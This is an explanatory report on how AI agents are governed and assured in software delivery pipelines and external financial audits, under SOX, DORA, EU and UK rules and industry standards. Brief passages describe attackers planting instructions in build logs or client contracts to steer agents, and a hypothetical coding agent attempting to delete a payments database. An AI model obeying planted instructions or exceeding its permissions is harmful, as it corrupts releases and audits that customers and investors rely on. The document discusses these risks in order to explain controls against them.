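# Assurance of AI agents in software delivery and financial audit

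## How software delivery and financial audit work, and what assurance means

Software delivery takes a code change from the person who wrote it to the live system that customers use. A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts, ending with an outside accountant's signed opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. In both, each step is done largely on trust in the output of earlier steps, and the customers who receive a bill or investors who buy shares usually cannot inspect any of the work. AI agents now carry out some of these steps, which raises the question of what would justify relying on them. Assurance is justified confidence that a system stays within stated limits, based on evidence that others can check.

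### Agents, swarms and orchestrators

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, such as a database connection or a terminal that runs commands. An agent chooses its next step, whereas a person using a chatbot prompts each action and looks at each answer. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), similarly describes an agentic system as one that pursues a goal across multiple steps without step-by-step human instruction. People may still set the goal, supply information and review the work at control points, which are defined moments when a person or a fixed rule must allow the agent to continue.

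An agent swarm consists of many agents that work on parts of one job and pass results to each other. The orchestrator is the agent or component that divides the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. Designers can give the orchestrator a fixed plan or let it make its own, which the FRC regards as more flexible and often riskier. If the orchestrator omits part of the goal at the start, every agent below it works from an incomplete goal. It can also lose track of the goal gradually, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once and may compress earlier instructions to make room.

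Bloomberg Law reported in *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) that the accounting firm KPMG planned to pilot orchestrators that choose agents for an audit task and launch the next steps. Use has extended to a trial in which more than 100 agents worked through every phase of a listed British company's audit, alongside the accountants doing the official audit, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026).

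### The delivery pipeline

The example in this section is a change at an imaginary company that sells maintenance contracts and bills for them with its own invoicing program. Customers have always paid monthly, and the sales department now wants to offer a yearly plan, paid in advance.

A developer starts by editing a separate copy of the code. An agent can do this from a written request. It finds the code that computes a bill, edits it, runs the program and tries again if something breaks.

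The next step is review. The author submits the change as a pull request, a page that shows the old and new lines side by side, and someone else reads it before it joins the main code. An agent can comment on the change or revise it in response to a reviewer's comments. Software teams also use review to apply segregation of duties, the rule that no one party can both make and approve the same change or transaction. It is unclear whether two agents running on the same model count as two parties.

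The build step turns the code and the outside libraries it needs into a package that can run. Builds often fail for routine reasons, such as a new version of a library, and an agent can read the error log, find the cause and write a fix. Tests then compare what the program does with what somebody decided it should do. For example, a yearly contract priced at £1,200 should produce an invoice for £1,200. Agents can write and rerun tests. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) describes a research agent that sets up and runs the test suites of arbitrary software projects. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and this limit matters more when one agent writes both the code and the tests.

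Release puts the package into production, meaning the live systems and data that customers depend on. Cautious teams release to a small share of customers first. An agent can start the release, or compare early figures from the new version with those from the previous one and recommend a halt. Monitoring tools then record errors, slow responses and failed payments, and an agent can link an unusual reading to a recent change. Repair means returning to the previous version or writing a fix, which goes through the steps again. Repairnator, an early research system, monitored the automated steps for failures, generated candidate patches and submitted them as pull requests for people to review.

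The automated steps, from build through test and release, form the delivery pipeline, which programmers also call CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment). The order varies, and many teams build and test both before and after review.

Barnes and colleagues distinguish between the data plane, where an agent acts within one run of the pipeline, and the control plane, the settings and approval gates that govern every later run. An agent acts on the data plane when it patches the billing code because a test failed, and on the control plane when it removes the rule requiring that test. Among the publicly documented systems they examined, they found none that let an agent change the control plane without human approval. Their evidence includes vendors' own documentation, and it cannot cover what individual companies have set up for themselves. They also worry about drift, in which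 a company first lets an agent write patches and later lets it edit the pipeline's configuration, with each extension looking reasonable when it is granted.

### The external audit

An audit starts from the company's own bookkeeping, which consists of recording sales and payments in a ledger, making adjustments and preparing the financial statements. Internal auditors, usually employees, check whether the company's processes work and report inside the company. The external auditor comes from an independent firm and may use more of the internal auditors' work the more competent and objective they are. *AS 2201*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US-listed companies, states that the external auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control over its reporting. An agent that posts invoices to the ledger is therefore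 doing bookkeeping, even if the auditor's agents run on the same model, and its output is something for the auditor to test.

The auditor looks for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large enough to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information the auditor uses to reach the conclusions on which the audit opinion is based. This includes information that contradicts management's claims.

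An audit begins by assessing where the accounts could be materially wrong. British auditors follow the FRC's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2025), which separates inherent risk from control risk. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to misstatement before considering the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls will fail to prevent or correct the misstatement in time. Change and complexity both raise inherent risk, so a new billing plan would attract the auditor's attention.

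An agent can help an auditor by reading documents. The FRC's guidance outlines a simpler language-model tool for board minutes. The tool summarises each meeting separately, searches all the minutes together for themes, and then merges the two results, with a citation for each statement. In this example, the auditor still reads the minutes.

The auditor next tests controls, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate, such as requiring a manager to approve every price change. The auditor examines instances of a control from across the year to see whether it operated. An agent can collect the approval records, compare each with the rule and list the exceptions. KPMG (2026) says its American audit platform automates parts of control testing and that auditors evaluate the results.

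The auditor then carries out substantive procedures, which test the transactions and balances themselves, for example by recalculating figures, matching ledger entries to contracts, and asking customers to confirm what they owe. KPMG (2025) listed expense vouching (matching a recorded expense to its supporting document) and the search for unrecorded liabilities among its agents' tasks. KPMG's press releases are good evidence of what the firm intends its agents to do, but not of how well they do it.

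Agents can also go through every contract where a person would examine a sample, although the FRC cautions that the evidence about each one may be less conclusive than traditional work would provide. In the guidance's second example, a tool extracts terms from contracts, scores each contract for risk and selects those above a threshold for the auditor to test. The tool can refer a doubtful point to a person, but people designed the whole workflow it follows. Under the PCAOB's standard on evidence, an auditor who selects items for a special characteristic cannot project the results to the rest of the population, so the auditor could not use errors in the risky contracts to estimate errors in the others.

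At the end of an audit, the auditor weighs the evidence, including any that conflicts, and reaches a conclusion. Agents can draft that conclusion and assemble the supporting file. A partner in the audit firm then signs the opinion, which offers reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement.

### Where the two chains meet

In a hypothetical case, the maintenance company gives the yearly plan to a group of coding agents. On 1 October a customer takes out a contract and receives a correct invoice for £1,200. The invoicing program also feeds the ledger, but the agents have reused the logic of the monthly plan, so the program counts the whole sum as revenue on the day of the invoice. By the end of the financial year on 31 December, the company has provided three months of service and earned £300. The other £900 is payment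 for work it still owes. If 10,000 customers took the plan that day, the accounts overstate revenue by £9 million.

Every invoice is correct, so no customer will complain. The tests that check invoice totals pass, and the monitoring tools record nothing unusual.

The auditor's agents can find the error in two ways. They can test the ledger by recalculating from contracts how much revenue belongs in the year. Or they can test the controls over the software change by checking who requested, wrote and approved it, which tests ran, and who could release it. These are IT general controls, the controls over access, changes and operations that keep financial systems reliable. Auditors care about them because programs produce most of a ledger. The PCAOB treats information that a company produces as more reliable when the company's controls over that information, including IT general controls, are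 effective.

Such controls also reduce the auditor's work. A fully automated calculation is not subject to human lapses, so AS 2201 lets an auditor who has tested one establish a baseline and skip the same tests the following year. The auditor must verify that the calculation has not changed since, and the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective and continue to be tested. The yearly plan invalidates that baseline for the revenue calculation. A company whose agents alter the program every week would be a poor candidate for this method, because the auditor has to consider, among other factors, how stable the software is and whether there is a reliable record of when programs went into production.

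Testing controls and testing the accounts directly do not replace each other. The same standard requires substantive procedures for every relevant claim in the accounts, however good the controls look, and it does not let the auditor conclude that a control works because the ledger has no errors. It would be more awkward if the company's coding agents and the auditor's testing agents shared an underlying model and misread the contract terms in the same way. That would be a common-cause error, in which a worker and its checker fail for the same reason.

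### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability is how consistently an agent does its job correctly, for example how many of a hundred requested billing changes come out right in both the invoice and the ledger. Safety is whether the harm from the incorrect changes stays tolerable. If the company had offered the yearly plan to twenty customers and checked their revenue before extending it to others, the same coding mistake would have misstated £18,000.

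Security is resistance to manipulation. Barnes and colleagues give the example of crafted log messages. An agent that repairs failed builds reads error output, so an attacker who can write into that output can try to steer the repair. Audit has its own version of this risk because the company under examination supplies much of what the auditor's agents read, and a dishonest company could plant instructions in a contract.

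An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others. A highly reliable agent is not safe if it has permission to delete the customer database, while a mediocre one may be safe if it only drafts text for a careful reviewer. A good score on ordinary tasks does not establish security, because an attacker chooses the inputs on which the agent fails. An agent can also do its own job correctly while the person using it makes a mistake. The FRC gives a hypothetical example in which a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and an auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the contracts as a whole and never looks for other obligations in them.

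A claim of assurance therefore has to name a use as well as a system. The FRC treats certification as an audit firm's own approval of a tool for a particular use, after evaluation and testing. How much confidence the firm needs in the tool for that use depends on what other checks are in place. In the board-minutes example, the firm can accept some omissions by the tool in testing because the auditor reads the minutes anyway. The FRC notes that the firm could tolerate fewer omissions if the auditor did not read them.

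### What different kinds of evidence can show

Laws and professional standards are the natural starting point because they specify who must show what, and to whom. Whether a given agent meets them is a separate question, which calculation can partly answer. Given an error rate for each step and an assumption about how often the errors coincide, one can calculate how often the whole chain fails. The assumption is the weak part of this calculation. If the coding agent and the auditor's agent misread the contract for the same reason, multiplying their error rates gives a far too low estimate of how often both are wrong.

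Controlled tests can supply the rates. An experimenter who plants the revenue error knows the right answer and can change one condition at a time. But the experimenter also chooses the task, and often picks one small enough to grade. In a parallel run, agents work with a real company's untidy records, doing the same job as a human team whose result is the one relied on. The agents are judged against the team's result, which may itself be wrong.

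Field data come from work that people do rely on, and they are far more plentiful. But teams that adopt agents early differ from teams that do not, so a difference in outcomes may have little to do with the agents. Surveys record what people believe about their own practice. Incident reports can trace how a failure got past each check, and one good report is enough to establish that such a failure is possible. Calculating a failure rate from these reports also requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, and an overstatement that no customer notices may never be reported.

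Controls are best judged last, against the ways agents are known to fail. For example, a second reviewer adds little protection against a mistake that both reviewers would make.

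## Legal duties and standards for software delivery

As of December 2026, a company whose agents change software has much the same legal duties as a company whose employees do. Legislators wrote most of the relevant texts before agents could do this work, and few mention it. Different texts apply to different companies. The imaginary seller of maintenance contracts would come under American law if its shares were listed in New York, under the EU's rules for financial firms if it sold insurance in the EU, and under the EU's product rules if it sold its invoicing program to other businesses.

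### Sarbanes-Oxley and financial software

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after what the PCAOB later called "spectacular audit failures and corporate malfeasance". Section 404(a) requires a listed company's management to assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective, and to publish the result. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to report on those controls, although Congress has since exempted many smaller and newly listed companies from this requirement.

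Section 404 does not list software controls, but companies keep them because a program that anyone can alter could put wrong figures into the ledger all year, and management could not then call its controls effective. The rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, require management to judge its controls against a recognised framework and keep documentation that reasonably supports its conclusion. The software controls involved are the IT general controls that auditors test. TIBCO's *Process Elements*, a software vendor's compliance guide, also counts program development among them.

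For the yearly billing plan, the documentation would include the request, the test results, the approval, the release date and a list of every person and agent account able to release a change. If the developers gave their agent a single account that can both edit the billing code and release it, the control over changes would have a gap, even if the agent never releases anything without permission.

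A material weakness is a deficiency in controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncorrected. Management cannot call its controls effective while a material weakness exists. An uncontrolled route into the revenue program could be a material weakness even in a year when the reported revenue is correct.

Neither section 404 nor the SEC's rules on it mention AI agents. The SEC defines internal control as a process that a company's board, management and "other personnel" carry out. Diana Mugambi argued in Compliance Week in January 2026 that assurance since Sarbanes-Oxley has rested on the assumption that people make the material decisions. This does not rule out automation, since auditors already accept fully automated calculations as controls. But a language model may give different answers to the same request. Management would need evidence of how an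 agent performs over many changes before relying on it as a control.

### EU financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their information and communication technology (ICT). A technical standard, Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, gives the details. Article 17, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management*, covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security settings. A firm must verify that each change meets its security requirements and have mechanisms that keep "the functions that approve changes" independent of the functions that request and implement them.

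This is the most explicit rule on segregation of duties in any of the laws covered here, and it applies to functions without mentioning persons. The article also requires a clear description of roles, including who ensures that the firm specifies and plans its changes, as Advisera's *Article 17* shows. The firm must document the purpose and timing of a change and prepare a way to reverse it if it fails. Emergency changes can go live first, but the firm must document, reassess and approve them afterwards. An agent could use this route to repair a payment system overnight, but the approving function would still have to examine the repair the next day.

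Certain small firms have a lighter duty. Article 38 in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* requires them to have a change procedure that includes recording, testing and approval, but has no clause on independence.

Other parts of the standard apply to agents without naming them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires dedicated accounts for administrative tasks where possible, tools that raise alerts about anomalous activity, and protection of the resulting records against tampering. Firms must test their continuity plans against severe but plausible scenarios. Their recovery plans must allow for insider attacks, the failure of a supplier, and a critical function whose quality deteriorates to an unacceptable level. This list covers a model vendor's outage and a model update that makes a bank's coding agent worse. Firms show compliance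 through change records, approvals, access logs and test reports, whether a person or an agent did the work.

### Software sold in the EU, and the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most software sold as a product in the EU. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market.

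A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of learning of it, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. If an attacker used crafted log messages to make a coding agent put malicious code into a release, the manufacturer would very probably have to report a severe incident. The revenue error in the yearly plan would not count because it has no effect on security. In addition, a company that uses its invoicing program only internally is not a manufacturer under the Act.

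From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a cybersecurity risk assessment, technical documentation, a machine-readable list of software components, and a process for handling vulnerabilities. They must keep the documentation current, which will take discipline if agents change the product every day. The Act has no separate rules for code written by agents, so manufacturers are responsible for it as they are for any other code.

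The EU AI Act does not classify an AI system as high-risk merely because it is used in software delivery or financial audit. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain product-safety laws. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and life insurance pricing, but not writing code, releasing it or examining accounts.

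An agent could still come within Annex III because of where it is used. The annex includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, and an agent that controls such a component could qualify. It also includes systems that allocate work to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits, so a company would need to be careful about letting an orchestrator assign reviews to staff in that way. A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk whether a person or an agent edits its code.

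The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives firms longer to prepare, but it does not resolve the uncertainty about how the Act would treat agentic AI in finance, which The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) described in December 2025.

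### The UK's financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, relies on its existing rules for AI. "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI," the FCA writes in describing its approach. The existing rules include handbook chapters on risk controls, outsourcing and operational resilience, according to *The FCA’s approach to AI*, a summary by the accountancy firm Buzzacott. They also include the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which named executives are accountable for their parts of the business.

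On 19 October 2026 the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. They cover AI that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another system or gives to its staff, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains. The scope includes a firm's operations, so it covers a bank's coding agents. The law firm stresses that the examples create no new requirements.

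The FCA regards it as good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI from the design stage. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), they need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what they are told. The FCA found that some firms had deployed tools before arranging governance. These firms had no clear way to escalate a problem, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, and other firms had gaps in documentation because they lacked structured testing and approval. Such gaps are a particular problem in software delivery, because a firm cannot reliably reconstruct an approval months after the release.

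The FCA also warned firms against relying too much on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. If a bank's reviewers keep rejecting the same kind of faulty change, the bank should correct the agent or change how it uses the agent.

According to the National Law Review, the FCA expects firms to stress-test AI systems, plan for failure, keep fallback options and know where they depend on a single model. Mondaq reports that the FCA also expects low-risk pilots and contracts that entitle the firm to notice of model updates. An update can change a coding agent's behaviour even if the firm's own software stays the same, so without notice the firm may not know that its earlier tests are out of date. In a Bank of England and FCA survey, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their highly material third-party systems, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services*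 (2026). These measures give a firm little protection because it remains responsible for the outcome.

In a speech on the same day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the FCA's chief data officer, Rusu (2026), said that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Agentic systems also need "continuous, conditional assurance", as reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. The Legal 500 describes the reporting requirement as an extension of the FCA's existing rules on major incidents. For a coding agent, a near-miss might be an attempt to delete a payments database that failed only because the agent lacked permission. A speech does not amend the FCA's handbook, so near-miss reporting looks more like a supervisory expectation than a settled rule with a defined threshold.

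The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, firms must be able to show that they understand their systems, how autonomous those systems are, and the controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". Firms and their senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the agent. The FCA can fine firms that break existing rules, ban individuals from regulated work, or prosecute.

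Its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, as The Paypers noted. A coding agent does none of these directly, but one that can release changes to a payment system could affect far more payments than an agent acting for one customer. On 30 October, the FCA and three other British regulators said in a joint statement on personal AI agents that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, according to The Legal 500's summary. This principle seems to apply equally well to coding agents.

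### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework. Version 1.1 dates from 2022, and NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. The framework describes practices for preparing an organisation, protecting its code, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. A company that follows it should be able to show who and what has access to the code, where each component came from, and what its reviews found. The access practice covers tools and services as well as staff, so it applies to AI agents, although it does not name them.

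Version 1.1 also distinguishes code review, in which a person reads the code, from code analysis, in which tools look for problems. The organisation decides whether to use one or both. An agent that examines another agent's change is therefore doing code analysis, even if its comments read like a colleague's. A 2024 companion document on generative AI covers the secure development of AI models, and it gives little help to a company whose developers are agents.

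NIST's newer work explicitly mentions agents. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. A February 2026 concept paper dealt with how organisations could identify agents, limit what they may do on someone's behalf, and log their actions. These documents show where NIST expects the evidence to come from, but companies cannot claim to comply with them because they are only proposals.

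Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification with one set of levels for builds and another for source code. The build levels set requirements for provenance, a record of who or what made an output, from which inputs and by which process. Level 1 requires this record, but it need not resist tampering. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record, which makes tampering evident. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing keys, so an agent that controls its own build steps should be unable to forge the record of what it built.

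SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added the source levels. Level 1 requires version control, and Level 2 requires a reliable history of changes. Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of the organisation's technical rules, and Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main code. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. On a plain reading, a change that an agent submits under its own account needs two human reviewers, but a developer who submits the agent's change under their own name needs only one. A company could therefore reach Level 4 even if the developer had barely read the agent's work.

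SLSA levels cover where software comes from and how changes to it are handled, so they provide no evidence that the software is correct. Software with the yearly plan's revenue error could still meet the highest level of both tracks.

The risks listed in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025 by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), include hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Another is the exploitation of people's trust in agents, such as when a confident explanation persuades a reviewer to approve a bad change. OWASP recommends countermeasures for each risk but does not set a standard that companies must meet or require them to file evidence. A company can use the list to decide what to test, but having a countermeasure for every risk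 would not show how often its agents fail.

### When one agent approves another's change

Suppose one agent writes the yearly billing plan, and a second reads the change, runs the tests and approves the release without any person looking at it. It is debatable whether this satisfies segregation of duties.

The argument for letting agents approve changes starts with DORA's technical standard, which requires independent functions but does not require people to perform them. A bank could put the approving agent under its risk department, give it a separate account and a model from a different vendor, and prevent the development team from altering its instructions. The agent that wrote a change could not release it. Companies already let automated tests block a release, and a tired human reviewer may approve a long change after a glance, while an agent can at least go through every line each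 time. The FCA's warning about excessive reliance on human intervention gives this argument some support, although the FCA was not endorsing agents as approvers.

However, segregation of duties deters fraud partly because two people would have to collude, and each could lose a job or go to prison, whereas agents face neither risk. Two agents that share a model can also make the same errors for the same reason, and even if their models differ, an attacker's instructions in a code comment could steer both. An engineer who can edit both agents' instructions can make one write a change and the other approve it, so that a single person has done both. Separate control over those instructions, which Barnes and colleagues would place on the control plane, therefore matters more here than the number of agents.

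The voluntary standards are the clearest on whether agents can replace human reviewers and approvers. SLSA's Source Level 4 requires humans, so two agents do not satisfy it. NIST's general catalogue includes an optional control, dual authorisation, under which two qualified individuals must approve and implement a change and are accountable for it. Two agents would not satisfy that either. The Secure Software Development Framework is more permissive because it accepts automated analysis in place of human review, but it does not settle who may approve a release.

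DORA only partly settles whether one agent may approve another agent's change. If the same team controls both agents, the approving function is not independent of the implementing one, and adding more agents does not change that. If separate departments control them, it is arguable whether DORA's wording permits the arrangement. Section 404 has no rule on whether an agent may approve changes. Management would have to treat the approving agent as a control and satisfy itself, and its auditor where required, that the agent catches errors that could be material. The FCA's publications do not forbid the arrangement, but under them a senior manager remains answerable for a change that no person has read. The Cyber Resilience Act does not regulate who approves a change.

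For changes that affect the ledger or customers' money, the safer reading is that the second agent is a useful test, but someone outside the development team must still approve the change. For minor changes, a company's approving function could decide in advance that routine library updates may go live if they pass every test, and let an agent judge which updates count as routine. Somebody would then be responsible for the rule, but nobody would have examined the particular update. Article 17 covers all changes, with no exception for routine ones, so an EU bank that worked this way would have to persuade its supervisor that approval in advance still counts as approval.

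## Legal duties and standards for auditors

When agents carry out part of an audit, the audit firm and the partner in charge are responsible for the result, as they would be if trainees had done the work. In Britain the partner signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. Under the Companies Act 2006, a qualified auditor who knowingly or recklessly causes the report to include something materially misleading commits a crime. In the US the firm signs the report and names the partner in a separate filing with the PCAOB. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that AI does not reduce an auditor's duties under auditing standards, professional regulation or common law. A regulator can therefore still fine the firm, and a client that suffers a loss can still sue it.

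It is less clear what the firm and the partner must do to meet this responsibility. Most binding rules predate agents, and most newer texts are guidance.

### The FRC's guidance of March 2026

On 30 March 2026, the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* announced guidance on generative and agentic AI, which the regulator called "the first from any audit regulator globally". The guidance has no legal force of its own, and *The risks and rewards of AI*, a briefing by the law firm RPC, describes it as non-prescriptive. The FRC said it was codifying good practice, not responding to poor audits. The binding duties are in the auditing standards and in ISQM (UK) 1, the British standard on quality management, which requires a firm to run a system that gives reasonable assurance that its people follow professional standards.

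A firm could therefore ignore the FRC's suggestions and still comply. This would be risky, because an inspector who found a faulty AI-assisted test would probably ask why the firm had not used the suggested safeguards. The lawyers Ko and Singh (2026) advise firms to check their practices against the guidance.

The FRC defines an agentic system as one that pursues a goal without step-by-step instruction. Its designers may even fix its work programme in advance, provided it moves from step to step without a person prompting each one. The definition therefore covers fairly modest tools as well as the hundred agents in KPMG's trial.

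The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology. Deficient output means the tool's answer is wrong or incomplete. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to compare each of a company's controls with set criteria and combine the results into an overall assessment, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that the controls share. The tool may therefore rate the controls too highly. At the maintenance company, the approval of code changes and the approval of price changes might both depend on one administrator's password. The tool would pass each control on its own, even though one stolen password would defeat both.

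In that example the tool did what the auditor asked, so the FRC counts a badly specified task as a cause of deficient output. It also counts poor decisions at control points, such as when an auditor lets an agent continue without understanding the task, and errors that arise as components pass work to each other.

Misuse occurs when the output is sound but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, an auditor may adopt a risk-assessment tool's output as the conclusion, not understanding that the firm intended the tool to inform the auditor's judgement.

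A non-compliant methodology is a mistake in the firm's own instructions. The tool works and the team uses it as the firm intended, but the audit still falls short of the standards. The FRC's example is a methodology for testing whole populations that overstates how persuasive the evidence about each item is. If a firm's manual told teams to stop asking customers to confirm what they owe whenever an agent had read all the contracts, every team that followed the manual would make the same mistake.

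### When a less reliable tool may be acceptable

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The FRC points out that the purpose of an audit is to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. A firm may tolerate a higher risk of deficient output from an AI procedure if sound output would reduce audit risk by much more than the alternatives would, provided that the expected audit risk is still lower.

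The FRC gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate the argument. Suppose the accounts contain a material misstatement, and that testing a sample of contracts would find it 70% of the time. An agent that reads every contract would find it 95% of the time when its output is sound, but never when its output is deficient. If its output is deficient in 10% of audits, the agent would find the misstatement in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. It would find the misstatement more often than sampling as long as its output was deficient in fewer than about 26% of audits.

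However, the relevant figure is the agent's failure rate in audits that contain a misstatement, not its average over all audits. That rate may be higher than the average, because the agent may fail mostly on unusual contracts, where misstatements may also be more common. If its output were deficient in 40% of the audits that contain a misstatement, it would find only 57% of the misstatements, and the sample would be the better test. The FRC's argument seems right in principle, but a firm that relies on it needs to have tested its tool on accounts that contain misstatements, and few firms will have many of those.

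### What firms have to record

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains what records a firm should keep about its AI tools, and which belong in the firm's central files or in the file for each audit. Inspectors still assess firms only against the standards. The FRC (2025) also meant the document to show technology suppliers what it expects of their customers.

A firm keeps a central record of what a tool does, when its use is appropriate, why the firm chose the underlying model, when it approved and retired each version, and why it is confident that the tool works. The audit file has a shorter description, with the version, any settings the team changed, and the prompts or data the team entered. It also explains why the team thought the tool suitable and how the team made sure the data were complete and accurate. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of this documentation it can keep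 centrally. The FRC does not want unnecessarily long files, and it accepts a less detailed record if the auditor has checked every output against the cited source.

If a vendor does not disclose how it built a tool, the firm can rely on independent assurance for some of the missing information. When the vendor updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm has to document how it ensures that the tool remains fit for purpose. Without this documentation, an inspector might be unable to establish which system did the work when an agent runs on a rented model.

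The FRC accepts approximate, after-the-fact explanations of how a model's inputs influenced its output, and does not require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. Such an explanation can help an auditor decide what to investigate, but it is weak evidence that an agent read a contract correctly. A record of the team's prompts omits the messages that agents in a swarm send each other, which a firm may need to find where an error began.

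### Passing agents' findings to the client

Auditors must stay independent of the companies they examine, and the rules restrict the advice they can give them. Agents that read all of a company's contracts may find information that has little to do with the accounts, such as which customers seem likely to leave, and the company might find this more useful than the audit. In November 2026 the FRC warned that using agents' insights to advise clients would pose a "distinct threat" to auditors' integrity and independence, The Irish Times reported.

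The warning came with guidance that the FRC published on 16 November. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the FRC wrote the guidance after auditors asked for help applying its Ethical Standard. The guidance covers auditors who pass insights to the company and those who give it access to the technology to produce its own. It adds no new requirements.

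*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) lists the four threats as management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity. A management threat arises if the auditor's insights effectively give the auditor a part in running the company. A self-review threat arises if auditors end up checking their own work, as they would if the maintenance company used its auditor's agent to calculate revenue every month. The self-interest threat is greater when the insight comes from technology that the company lacks, because the auditor may appear to be demonstrating the technology to win future work. The familiarity threat grows if the auditor regularly offers insights on unrelated subjects and starts to look too close to management. The FRC's test is how the situation would look to an objective, reasonable and informed outsider.

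If the auditor's agents find that the yearly plan has caused revenue to be overstated by £9 million, the auditor can and must report it. Wraight notes that a communication required by an auditing standard poses no threat to independence, and that auditors need not document a formal analysis of every insight. Advice on which customers to move to the yearly plan would be much harder to defend, because that work is not part of the audit.

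The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) issues the international ethics code. Under revisions that took effect in December 2024, an audit firm that sells or licenses a tool to a client is providing whatever service the tool performs, and the usual independence rules apply. The revisions also require accountants to determine whether a technology's output is appropriate for their purpose. In the United States, the SEC bars auditors from designing or implementing a client's financial information system unless they can reasonably conclude that they will not have to audit the results. An audit firm's agents could therefore report the fault in the invoicing program, but they could not rewrite the program.

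Firms may also be too lenient towards their own tools. According to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*, the CCAB, an umbrella group of accountancy bodies in Britain and Ireland, has issued a statement that identifies a self-review threat when a firm uses an AI system it helped design. Read literally, this covers KPMG's trial, since a KPMG team built the agents. The CCAB also sees a self-interest threat in relying on AI to cut costs at the expense of quality.

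### American rules

The PCAOB wrote its main standards with human auditors in mind. AS 1105 requires auditors to obtain enough evidence, and that evidence must be relevant and reliable. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality, so if an agent misreads contracts, having it read all of them does not solve the problem.

In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis of electronic information. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first affect the 2026 accounts. An auditor who uses set criteria to pick out items to investigate must consider whether they indicate a misstatement, a weak control or a risk that the auditor had missed. Management's explanation is not enough without supporting evidence. If the auditor uses one procedure for several purposes,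 it must achieve each one. For example, an agent could read a company's contracts both to assess risk and to test revenue, but a reading thorough enough for the risk assessment might be too superficial for the revenue test.

The supervision standard, AS 1201, is harder to apply to agents. It makes the engagement partner responsible for supervising the team, and how much supervision each member needs depends partly on their knowledge, skill and ability. A partner can judge a trainee from qualifications and past work, but an agent may answer a hard accounting question and then misread a date, so its best work is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs.

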